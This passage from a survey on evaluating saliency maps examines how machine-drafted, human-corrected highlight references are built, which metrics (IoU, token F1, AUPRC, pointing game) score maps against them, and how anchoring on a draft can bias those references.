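where $G$ is the set of spans the experts marked and $P$ the set the model marked (an empty set counts as size 1 in the denominators). The weights $\alpha$ set the relative cost of missed and extra spans. Boundaries have to match exactly, so a span that is one word too long counts as both a miss and an extra.

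The system then passes the worst failures to a language model, which proposes a revised description. The revision has to state general rules and may not copy the examples. The system annotates the 15 examples again and keeps the revision only if the measured error falls.

This explicitly tests whether a new rule helps, which an ordinary argument between annotators does not. But it shows only that the rule helps one language model (GPT-5.5 in these experiments) reproduce 15 expert answers, and people might need different wording. In *Goldsmith*, people also correct doubtful annotations. Li, Zhang and colleagues simulated this step in the benchmark runs by copying the datasets' existing answers, so the results don't show how well real annotators would do it.

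### What a project needs to record

A reader who wants to know what a corrected reference is worth needs at least three facts about it.

The source of the draft highlights can bias the evaluation. If a saliency method drafts them and annotators leave most of them unchanged, that method will later score well against the references partly because it helped make them. The same problem arises when a language model drafts the highlights and the method being evaluated was trained on that model's output.

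The share of edits shows how much the annotators contributed, but a low share could mean either that the drafts were good or that the annotators approved them without much thought. Separate counts of deletions and additions are more informative than a single total. If annotators deleted many words but added almost none, they may never have searched the unmarked text.

Readers also need to know who wrote the guidelines. Researchers who propose a new saliency method often write the guidelines, choose the model that drafts the highlights and recruit the annotators themselves. They may favour short highlights or whole phrases without noticing that this suits their own method. Publishing the guidelines at least lets others check for this bias.

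### Language-model highlights for SST-2 and CoLA

SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and CoLA contains sentences labelled grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. Neither dataset came with word highlights. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) needed highlights to train and test ExpNet, a small network that learns to use a language model's attention weights to predict which words people would highlight.

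Mihaila first compared four language models on HateXplain, which people had highlighted from scratch, and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For SST-2 and CoLA, Mihaila prepared 30 human-highlighted examples per dataset and used them to refine the instructions over seven versions. Mihaila instructed Claude to predict the label, highlight the words that justified it, and briefly explain its reasoning. Claude then annotated the training data, and Mihaila kept only the examples whose labels it had predicted correctly. After light spot checks, Mihaila also removed incoherent or diffuse highlights. This left 5,971 training examples for SST-2 and 2,426 for CoLA.

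With the chosen instructions, Claude highlighted 77% of the words that people had marked in SST-2 (recall), and people had marked 58% of the words that Claude highlighted (precision). On CoLA, recall was 92% and precision was 85%. If Claude's drafts for the SST-2 test set were about as accurate, an annotator would have had to delete roughly four in ten of the highlighted words to match human highlights. Mihaila doesn't give an edit count, which would show whether anything like this happened.

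Mihaila describes the human annotation in two ways that are hard to reconcile. According to the main text, two people independently annotated the test sets, which contain 436 examples for SST-2 and 161 for CoLA. According to the appendix, two people independently verified "a subset of LLM-generated rationales" from those test sets, 195 for SST-2 (45% of the test set) and 51 for CoLA (32%). Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.64 on CoLA. Mihaila doesn't explain where the references for the remaining examples came from.

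Nor does the appendix specify what the two people could change. "Verify" could mean any of the following:

- They accepted or rejected each highlight as a whole. The words would then be Claude's, and the alpha would measure agreement about which highlights were good enough.
- They added and deleted words. These would be corrected references in the full sense, and the alpha would probably compare the two edited versions word by word.
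- They marked the sentences afresh and then compared the result with Claude's highlights. This would fit the main text best, but it is an unusual use of "verify".

The description establishes only that two people checked some of Claude's highlights. Their agreement, an alpha of 0.84, is far above the 0.3 or so that Sullivan and colleagues found when people highlighted film reviews from scratch. Mihaila attributes the high agreement to clear sentiment words such as "excellent", and SST-2's sentences are also much shorter than full reviews. However, two people who lightly edit the same draft will agree on most words whether or not the draft is any good, so the alpha doesn't settle how thoroughly they corrected the highlights.

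Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the same procedure in a second paper, *LIME-LLM*. They test a new saliency method on 50 examples each from SST-2, CoLA and HateXplain, and describe the references as human-annotated. Their appendix repeats the three stages, the subset sizes and the alphas, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence that the procedure works. It again gives no count of edits or list of permitted changes. They identify the source of the machine highlights as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main text but Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the appendix. They promise to release the annotation guidelines in a public repository once the paper is accepted.

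The source of the drafts matters for interpreting ExpNet's results. On SST-2, ExpNet scored 0.398 on token F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall over marked words), while the best of 13 other methods scored 0.350. ExpNet had trained on HateXplain and on Claude's highlights for CoLA before that test. The other methods had not trained on any highlights, so part of ExpNet's lead could come from learning Claude's highlighting style. The HateXplain result is better evidence because people marked those references without a draft. ExpNet had trained only on Claude's highlights for that test and still led by 0.473 to 0.396. A shared style can't easily explain that lead, although Mihaila used HateXplain to choose Claude.

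Claude's highlights also affected the rival methods. Mihaila turned each rival's scores into a highlight by keeping the top-scoring words, up to the average length of the training highlights, which came from Claude for both SST-2 and CoLA. That average was 3 words for SST-2 and 15 for CoLA. Fifteen words is surprisingly many for grammatical errors, which Mihaila describes as localised.

### Adjusting a model's attention maps in images

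Image researchers usually use the saliency map of the model they want to improve as a draft annotation. In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify people in photographs as men or women. Its maps sometimes highlighted a bicycle or a horse instead of the person. To correct this, they developed GRADIA, a training method that uses human-adjusted maps.

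One annotator looked at the maps for 750 photographs and answered two yes/no questions about each: whether the highlighted area contained the details needed to classify the person, and whether it contained irrelevant details. A map counted as reasonable only if it contained the needed details and no irrelevant ones, and 232 maps (31%) failed. The annotator then "adjusted" those maps and another 63 that were reasonable but belonged to photographs the network had misclassified, for a total of 295.

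To "adjust" a map, the annotator used a line-drawing tool to outline the area the network should have relied on, and this outline replaced the map. Each adjusted map is therefore a new drawing, rather than the old highlight with its edges moved, made by someone who had just seen and judged the machine-generated map. Gao and colleagues document the edits better than most, since they report how many maps the annotator judged, rejected and redrew, but they don't report how far the new outlines differed from the old maps.

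The researchers used these 295 outlines to train the network, not to score its maps. For scoring, a person marked the relevant area in each of 750 other photographs. Maps were scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two highlights share divided by the total area they cover together. The average IoU was 0.23 for a network fine-tuned without the outlines and 0.36 for one fine-tuned with all 295.

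In a second experiment, comparing maps with the areas people had outlined and asking people yes/no questions about the maps gave conflicting results. The Attention Branch Network, an older method that also trains on adjusted maps, raised average IoU from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of maps that a majority of three participants considered reasonable fell from 22.9% to 5.9%. The new maps covered the person better but also spread over the surroundings, and 706 of the 750 included irrelevant objects.

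Other systems collect clicks instead of outlines. *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that shows the user the network's map on top of the image. The user left-clicks the centre of a region that the network should use and right-clicks a region that it should ignore. Users don't have to click on every relevant region. During retraining, the system penalises the network if the centre of its map is far from the left clicks or if any weight remains in the rejected regions. These clicks can steer a network, but they would be a poor reference for measuring overlap because they don't mark the boundaries of the relevant regions.

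### Post-edited translations

People correct machine translations for practical reasons, and researchers can reuse the corrections as references. The models to be explained are quality-estimation models, which read a sentence and its machine translation and predict how good the translation is. Highlighting the wrong words is a natural way to explain a low score. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) lists such highlights among the main kinds of explanation for translation scores and points out that the highlighted words are natural candidates for post-editing.

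*Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* (Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras, 2021) tests saliency methods against corrections by professional translators, who had edited machine translations into English from Romanian, Estonian and Nepali. A program aligned each machine translation with its edited version and labelled the words the translator had changed "BAD" and the rest "OK". The "BAD" words are the reference. In one example from Estonian, the edited version reads "Evald cannot believe that Pille is so attached to her." The machine translation had "You" instead of "Evald" and "Pilate" instead of "Pille", so a good saliency map should give those two words high scores.

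This differs from ordinary correction because translators correct a draft translation rather than a highlight, and their edits become the reference. The share of edits is therefore always known. Translators changed 21% of the words in the Romanian test set, 28% in the Estonian and 65% in the Nepali. They were trying to produce a good translation rather than explain a score, so they had little reason to favour one saliency method over another.

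Fomicheva and colleagues acknowledge that a changed word isn't always an error and that the labels don't show how serious an error is. A translator may replace a correct word because another fits better after a change elsewhere in the sentence. The quality model might rightly ignore that word, but its map would still lose points. A mistranslated name and a minor slip also count the same, although they should affect the predicted quality very differently. Researchers accept these labels because detailed error annotation by bilingual experts costs too much at the scale they need for training.

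A good result is also less impressive when translators changed a larger share of the words. In 84% of sentences translated poorly from Romanian, the word that Integrated Gradients ranked highest was one the translator had changed, compared with 40% for random scores. For poor translations from Nepali, the figure was 91%, but random scores already reached 76% because translators had changed most of the words.

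### How well recent projects document their edits

Since 2025, researchers have mostly had people check longer machine output, such as written solutions and explanations. The projects differ in how much they report about these checks.

*OMIBench* (2026) is a set of olympiad problems that require reasoning over several images. Language models drafted the solutions, and people verified and refined all of them under detailed written guidelines. The annotators first had to agree with an expert on at least 80% of a 30-item test. They also needed experience in professional competitions and training to at least bronze-medal level. These requirements are good evidence that the annotators could recognise a wrong solution, but they don't show how many solutions the annotators changed.

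*OpenVAM* (Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues, 2026) collected short explanations of why people look at certain parts of an image or web page. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the explanations from the image and a saliency map of where people had looked, using the form "object (location): reason". An expert checked that the object was visible and that its location matched the map, and corrected the explanations that failed. As described, the check does not cover the reason, which is the hardest part to get right.

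In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated highlights instead of editing them. The highlights marked errors in machine-written solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems. Raters scored each set from 1 to 5 for accuracy (whether the marked words contained errors) and completeness (whether the marks covered the major errors). The averages were 4.63 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. These high ratings suggest that few highlights were badly wrong, but they don't identify or correct the wrong words. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, helped the raters, so their scores were not fully independent of machine judgement.

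| Project | What the machine drafted | What people did | Reported evidence about the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihaila; Mihaila and colleagues | Word highlights | Verified 195 and 51 examples | Agreement only; permitted changes not specified |
| Gao and colleagues | Attention maps | Judged 750 maps and redrew 295 | Counts of rejected and redrawn maps |
| Fomicheva and colleagues | Translations | Edited the wording | Share of words changed, by language |
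| *Verifying the Verifiers* | Written reasoning | Answered two yes/no questions | 65 annotations revised in 106 cases |
| *OMIBench* | Written solutions | Verified and refined all of them | Annotators' training and entry test |
| Hooshanfar and colleagues | Explanations of gaze maps | Checked object and location, corrected failures | No share of failures in the main text |

### Speed, coverage and consistent boundaries

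The best evidence that drafts save time comes from a different annotation task. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with the Global Terrorism Database, whose staff read news reports and record facts about each attack using a formal codebook. Experts recorded nine variables, including the country, the target and the number of people killed, for 212 sets of reports, working either alone or with answers drafted by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. They took 25% less time with the drafts. They adopted the machine's answer about 60% of the time according to the abstract, or two-thirds according to the main text.

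Experts accepted the model's draft of the country 92% of the time, but its draft of the location only about 40%. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly each is defined, since a location can be anything from a broad region to a particular site. For one attack in Myanmar, the model gave the administrative area but experts preferred the village. If the same holds for highlights, drafts will save more time when the guidelines specify where a highlight should end.

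The drafting model also needs the guidelines. GPT-4o-mini had not received the codebook, under which an assassination carried out with explosives counts as an assassination, not a bombing. When the researchers added definitions of the variables to its instructions, its answers improved significantly for six of the nine variables. Most of the models they tested still often invented an answer when the reports contained none. Annotators who correct highlights may face a similar problem, since a drafting model may mark something even in a text that contains no evidence for the label.

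The 25% saving may not carry over to highlights. A report usually either gives the number of deaths or doesn't, so an expert can check a drafted number quickly. To check highlights properly, an annotator has to read the whole text for missing evidence, which is most of the work of highlighting it from scratch. The experts in this study were also highly trained. New staff at the database attend about eight hours of presentations and then spend 25 to 40 hours on supervised practice.

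For images, He and colleagues timed 16 people as they marked the relevant regions with either clicks or hand-drawn polygons. Clicking took 6.68 seconds per image, 23% less than the 8.66 seconds for polygons. Clicking was probably faster because it gives less detail. Some participants preferred polygons because they show a region's shape. When the system chose images with typical attention maps instead of choosing them at random, clicking took 5.31 seconds. He and colleagues suggest that people decided faster because these images contained similar mistakes. Projects that correct text highlights could also try grouping drafts with similar errors.

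Checking many maps takes a long time even when each check is quick. Gao and colleagues calculated that, at 10 seconds per map, a participant would need more than eight hours to judge 3,000 maps. They had expected the yes/no questions to be light work, but the fastest participant took three days and the slowest a week. Machine drafts also cost money. Mihaila stopped at about 6,000 training examples for SST-2 because of the cost of running Claude.

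A second argument for correction is that it can improve coverage. The lower cost per example lets researchers build references for datasets that have none, as with SST-2 and CoLA. A draft can also help annotators find evidence they would have missed, particularly in long texts, where they tend to stop once they have found enough. This benefit depends on the draft's recall. On SST-2, Claude missed 23% of the words that people had marked, and an annotator who checks only the words Claude marked will miss them too.

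Drafts may also make boundaries more consistent, because a single model with fixed instructions is likely to treat similar phrases more alike than several people would. But the model can be consistently wrong. Claude's precision of 0.58 on SST-2 means that it tended to mark words that people had left out, and annotators who fix only obvious mistakes would carry this tendency into every reference. Boundaries are also hard to check. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports that the raters' accuracy score was 4.69 for mathematics and science but 4.40 for code, and attributes the lower score to unclear boundaries between code tokens rather than wrongly identified errors.

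## How a saliency map is scored against a reference

Most references only separate the marked parts of an input from the unmarked ones. To compare a saliency map with one, researchers can choose a cut-off that reduces the map to a highlight, or keep the map's numbers and check whether the marked parts rank near the top. They have not settled on a standard. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups.

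### Overlap at a fixed cut-off

The film review from the correction example, "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving", has the reference {acting, superb, moving}. A saliency method might score "superb" 0.9, "drags" 0.7, "moving" 0.6, "acting" 0.3, and the other six words lower. Keeping the top three words would produce the highlight {superb, drags, moving}.

Let $H$ be the highlight and $R$ the reference. The two most common measures of overlap are

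$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

where precision is $|H \cap R| / |H|$ and recall is $|H \cap R| / |R|$. The highlight and the reference share two words and cover four between them, so IoU is 0.50. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so token F1 is 0.67.

IoU and F1 both penalise extra words as well as missing ones. For a single text, either score can be calculated from the other, since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$, and F1 is higher when the overlap is partial. An F1 of 0.67 in one paper is therefore no better than an IoU of 0.50 in another.

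The result depends heavily on how many words are kept:

| Words kept | Precision | Recall | IoU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 (all) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The map is the same in every row. Mihaila used the same cut-off for every text in a dataset. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* computes IoU by keeping as many parts of each input as the annotators marked, which would be three words here. This is convenient, but it gives the saliency method part of the answer, because the length comes from a reference that a real user would not have. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reports scores both at matched length and averaged over 19 cut-offs.

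The length of the reference affects the scores just as much. If the guidelines had asked for whole phrases, the reference might be "the acting is superb and moving", and the same three-word highlight would have an F1 of 0.44 and an IoU of 0.29. If the annotator had marked only "superb", the scores would be 0.50 and 0.33. The drop in F1 from 0.67 would be due to the guidelines, not the saliency method.

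### Matching whole phrases

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven text datasets with human highlights into a common format and proposed shared measures for them. Besides token F1, they included a score for matching spans (unbroken stretches of text). They thought that requiring exact matches would be too harsh, since one extra word prevents a match but usually doesn't change the meaning. A predicted span therefore counts as a match if its IoU with any reference span is greater than 0.5. IoU-F1 is the F1 score computed from these matches.

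In the example, the reference consists of three one-word spans, because "is" and "and" separate them. "Superb" and "moving" match and "drags" does not, so IoU-F1 is 0.67. If the reference is the six-word phrase instead, "superb" and "moving" each have an IoU of only 1/6, and IoU-F1 falls to 0. The threshold can also be strict for short spans. For example, "is superb" does not match "superb", because their IoU is exactly 0.5.

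IoU-F1 therefore tests boundaries as well as content, and it can reverse the ranking given by token F1. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of a model that selects words and then classifies the review from those words alone. The version trained on human highlights scored higher than the version trained without them on IoU-F1 (0.124 against 0.012) but lower on token F1 (0.285 against 0.322).

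Researchers also use the name "IoU-F1" for different formulas. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) keeps the 0.5 threshold. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) defines IoU-F1 as $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, which equals token F1 for a single text. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* averages the best IoU for each span, without a threshold. For the three-word highlight and the six-word reference, the three formulas give 0, 0.44 and 0.13.

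### Scoring the ranking or the highest point

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing a cut-off. The evaluator lowers the cut-off one word at a time and plots precision against recall. A common way to calculate the area is average precision, which takes the precision at the rank of each reference word and averages the results:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{w \in R} \text{precision at the rank of } w$$

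"Superb" ranks first, where precision is 1. "Moving" ranks third, where it is 2/3, and "acting" ranks fourth, where it is 3/4. The average of these three precisions is 0.81. ferret, a software library for testing explanations of language models, instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.76 for the same map.

A method gets a higher AUPRC for ranking reference words above other words, however small the difference in their scores. "Drags" could have scored 0.89 or 0.61 without changing the result. Other measures use the size of the scores. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, says it is particularly common to add up the scores inside the reference, often as a share of the total. If the six unlisted words score zero, that share is 1.8 out of 2.5, or 0.72.

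The pointing game looks only at the highest-scoring location. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it for photographs: a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the named category, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy for a category is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and the overall score is the average across categories. They allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the object, because one of the methods produced maps only 7 pixels across on the shorter side. In the film-review example, "superb" is in the reference, so the map scores a hit. It would do so even if every other word were in the wrong order.

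A method that points to an object accurately can still cover it badly. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves mainly the most distinctive part of the animal. On PASCAL VOC, a standard photograph collection, the subtraction raised pointing accuracy from 79.3% to 85.1%. They also used the maps to draw boxes around the main objects in ImageNet photographs and scored the boxes by IoU, which requires coverage of the whole object. On this test, the subtraction raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%.

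### Chance and trivial baselines

Three words picked at random from the ten-word example would score an average F1 of 0.30, and highlighting the entire text would score 0.46. A random ranking has an average precision of about 0.45, which makes the map's 0.81 less impressive. In a long text with few marked words, a random ranking would score close to zero.

DeYoung and colleagues reported random baselines for the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of three saliency methods. One of these methods, LIME, makes many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the network's outputs for those copies.

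| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about long passages) | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

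Attention gets its highest score in the table on CoS-E, which is also the highest score overall, but random scores do almost as well there, probably because the references cover much of each short question. Attention's lower score on BoolQ is far stronger evidence of agreement with people. The networks are from 2019 and long out of date, but a current model's score is just as hard to interpret without a baseline.

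On images, a method can often score well from position alone, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. In the 2016 pointing experiments, always pointing at the centre of the photograph scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, while one saliency method scored 68.1% with one of the networks. Pointing at the centre scored 27.7% on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. Zhang and colleagues also reported results for a harder subset of photographs, in which the object covered less than a quarter of the picture and another category was present. On the harder PASCAL VOC photographs, pointing at the centre scored 42.6%. A random baseline would not have shown how well a method can score from position alone.

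### How well one person matches another

The other point of comparison is the score a person gets against the same reference. In ERASER, human token F1 ranged from 0.617 on BoolQ to 0.871 on FEVER, so a saliency method that reached 0.6 would be near human agreement on BoolQ and well below it on FEVER.

Some of these human scores are probably too high. For film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks. On film reviews, which had two annotators each, average recall was 0.989. If a word needed both annotators' marks to enter the reference, each annotator would automatically have marked nearly all of the reference. A saliency map doesn't contribute to the reference, so a fairer comparison would score each person against a reference made entirely by others.

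### Radiologists and saliency maps on chest X-rays

CheXlocalize, a 2022 benchmark, makes this fairer comparison. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the findings under the same instructions and marked the most representative point of each. The benchmark scored these three radiologists and seven saliency methods against the first two radiologists' outlines, using mean IoU and hit rate, the pointing game's measure.

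Grad-CAM, applied to the DenseNet121 network, did best overall among the saliency methods. Averaged over the ten findings, its mean IoU was 24% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% below. The IoU gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76%. Grad-CAM did worse on small findings and complicated shapes. Its low resolution is a plausible reason, since the researchers stretched a grid of 14 by 14 values over images that were usually about 2,000 pixels on each side.

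On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 128% higher than the radiologists'. This gap reflects the limits of the human benchmark at least as much as Grad-CAM's performance, because radiologists use some discretion in drawing the edge of a finding. Even their best mean IoU, for an enlarged heart, was only 0.72. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs on any finding. Hit rate is probably the better measure when experts agree on where a finding is but not on where it ends.

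A low score also does not show what went wrong. The classifier was very good at detecting medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes, yet Grad-CAM's hit rate for them was only 0.355. The network may have relied on something other than the device, or it may have relied on the device and Grad-CAM misrepresented this. The benchmark's creators concluded that their test could not tell these two cases apart.

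Researchers still use the benchmark. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) applies both measures to a new kind of classifier, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) compares the hit rates of multimodal language models with those of the radiologists and Grad-CAM. Radiologists still locate findings more accurately than saliency maps do. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of 520 findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Across all annotated findings, DenseNet-121's hit rate was 54.1% on the Stanford X-rays that CheXlocalize uses and 32.7% on X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam.

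The same network's hit rate for an enlarged heart was 96.4% on X-rays from a third source, the US National Institutes of Health. But the heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so a method could score well by pointing there every time. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tests for this by measuring how much of a score remains when a displaced copy replaces the original box. The remaining score is not evidence that anyone located the finding. The researchers constructed this baseline in four ways. Radiologists scored above all four versions, while the models' localisations scored above none. This is more serious for the models than a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points, because it suggests that much of their score could come from where findings usually occur.

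### Graded masks, object outlines and ratings

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, tested which kind of reference better predicts people's opinions of a map. They made Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and scored each map against two references, an outline of the whole animal and a soft, graded mask made from the marks of ten annotators. The annotators tended to mark faces, while the outline gives every part of the body equal weight.

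To avoid a cut-off, they used the mean absolute error between the map's value $s_i$ and the reference's value $m_i$ at each of $N$ pixels:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_i - m_i|$$

A map scores higher on this measure the more closely it matches the gradations of the reference. It also earns credit for every unmarked pixel it leaves dark, which can be most of the picture. In the film-review example, with zeros for the six unlisted words, the map scores 0.81 and a completely blank map scores 0.70.

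Then 200 people rated how well the maps explained the label, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with the scores from the graded masks and 0.27 with the scores from the outlines, so even the graded-mask scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in ratings. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.90 with each other, so they ordered the maps similarly, but the scores differed significantly.

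Some of the mismatch came from the raters. Mohseni and colleagues found that people paid less attention to highlighted background than to missing parts of the animal, but the formula counts both errors equally. People also rated LIME's blocky maps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones, which the scores did not explain. The experiment covered two animals and one image classifier, so the exact correlations may not apply to other tasks.

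### Evidence for medical codes

Hospitals assign standard codes to a patient's diagnoses and procedures, and models can predict these codes from the discharge summary. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had an annotator with a medical degree mark all the text that supported each code in 150 summaries. They compared these marks with the attention maps of three coding models and with the text that general language models highlighted as evidence when given the code.

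| Source of the highlight | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2-Flash (language model) | 30.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3 (language model) | 27.8% |
| Matching medical terms to codes | 6.3% |
| LAAT (coding model) | 5.0% |
| PLM-ICD (coding model) | 4.3% |
| CAML (coding model) | 3.1% |

The cut-off explains part of this large gap. Li and colleagues kept the 200 tokens with the most attention for each code, so PLM-ICD's highlights contained 173,633 tokens, while the references contained 12,517. Even if those highlights had included every reference token, their F1 would have been about 13%. The language models could mark any number of tokens, so their F1 had no such limit.

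In a separate test on the 50 most common codes, reducing the cut-off from 200 tokens to 50 raised PLM-ICD's F1 from 2.9% to 8.1%. Gemini scored 29.4%. PLM-ICD's 50-token highlights were still about six times as long as the references and contained 28% of the reference tokens. Gemini's were less than twice as long as the references and contained 41%. So Gemini matched the annotator much better, but the gap was smaller than the first comparison suggests. Gemini's task was to find evidence for a given code, so its highlights don't explain how PLM-ICD predicted that code.

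PLM-ICD's 200 highlighted tokens made up only 11% to 16% of a summary but contained 32% of the reference tokens. This is at least twice what chance would give, although Li and colleagues describe the highlights as randomly distributed. A second annotator marked the evidence for some of the codes in 13 summaries and reached an F1 of 53.3% against the first. Gemini's F1 of 30.1% is therefore more than half the human level, but that level comes from only 13 summaries.

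Li and colleagues also gave Gemini examples of the annotator's marks from five summaries for each of five common codes. For high blood pressure, its F1 rose from 27.0% to 53.8%, mainly because it marked fewer tokens in total (182, down from 526) while still finding almost the same share of the reference tokens (88 of 145, compared with 92 of 155).

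## How the machine's draft influences the corrected reference

People who correct a draft highlight may produce a different reference from the one they would have marked on their own, even if they are free to change every word. The main reason is anchoring. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, trace the term to a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that even uninformative starting values can bias numerical estimates. Later experiments found a weaker form of the effect in experts.

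A draft highlight carries information, so it is reasonable for it to influence annotators somewhat. But the finished reference doesn't show whether an annotator kept a word because the highlight drew their attention to evidence they would have overlooked, or because the word was borderline and leaving it alone was easier than deciding.

### Why the drafting system gains

Suppose an annotator working alone would mark {superb, moving} in the film review "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving". If the same annotator instead corrects the draft {plot, acting, superb}, as in the earlier example, the result is {acting, superb, moving}.

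Suppose a rival system highlights {drags, superb, moving}. Token F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the highlight and the reference. The drafting system's highlight shares one word with the from-scratch reference and scores 2/5, or 0.40. The rival's shares two and scores 4/5, or 0.80. Against the corrected reference, both share two words and score 4/6, or 0.67. The two systems now tie, even though neither highlight changed and the annotator fixed two real mistakes in the draft.

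The word "acting" accounts for the whole shift. It makes the reference longer, which lowers the rival's score, and it gives only the drafting system an extra match. Less thorough correction distorts the comparison further:

| What the annotator did | Reference | Drafting system | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked without a draft | {superb, moving} | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Deleted "plot" and added "moving" | {acting, superb, moving} | 0.67 | 0.67 |
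| Only added "moving" | {plot, acting, superb, moving} | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Only deleted "plot" | {acting, superb} | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the annotator removed the draft's obvious error but did not search the unmarked words, and the two systems have swapped scores.

The draft's influence matters most when the drafting system is one of the systems being compared. If it isn't, a word left over from the draft, such as "acting", lowers the score of every system that didn't mark it, which may not change the ranking. But systems related to the drafter also benefit, such as a newer version of the same model or a network that learned from the drafter's output, as ExpNet did from Claude's highlights.

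### A test with two competing systems

Berzak and colleagues tested for this advantage with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. An annotator labels each word with its part of speech, the word it depends on, and the type of relation between them. The researchers took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and produced three references for each. For the first, one person annotated the sentence from scratch and a second reviewed the result. For the other two, a third person corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected that of another parser, RBG. The table gives the share of words for which each parser got both the dependency and the relation right.

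| Reference | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated by a person, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers were level on the human reference, but each outscored the other on the reference corrected from its own output, by 4.3 and 3.5 percentage points. Researchers with only one of the corrected references would have concluded that the parser used to draft it was better. Each parser also scored 2 to 3 points higher on the reference corrected from the other's output than on the human one. Berzak and colleagues attribute this to tendencies the two parsers share, so a corrected reference can favour a system even when the draft came from a different one.

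Some of the gain could have come from cases where two analyses were equally good. To check, a fifth person ranked the competing annotations without knowing their source. The human reference ranked higher in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of annotation. When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser had given, the human alternative ranked higher 74% to 85% of the time, so reviewers had let through many errors.

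The five reviewers were also unusually well prepared. They were students with two months of training, and each had annotated about 800 sentences in an earlier project. They didn't know whether an annotation came from a person or a parser. To approve a line, they had to delete a special character, a step meant to prevent passive approval.

Grammatical annotation resembles highlighting in that annotators decide on each word and the score counts matching words, but its guidelines are much more detailed. People who highlight film reviews from scratch agree far less than these annotators did, so a draft could influence more borderline words. We can reasonably expect at least as much anchoring in highlights, although the size of the effect in points won't carry over. The design would be easy to repeat with two saliency methods.

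### Evidence from highlights and boundaries

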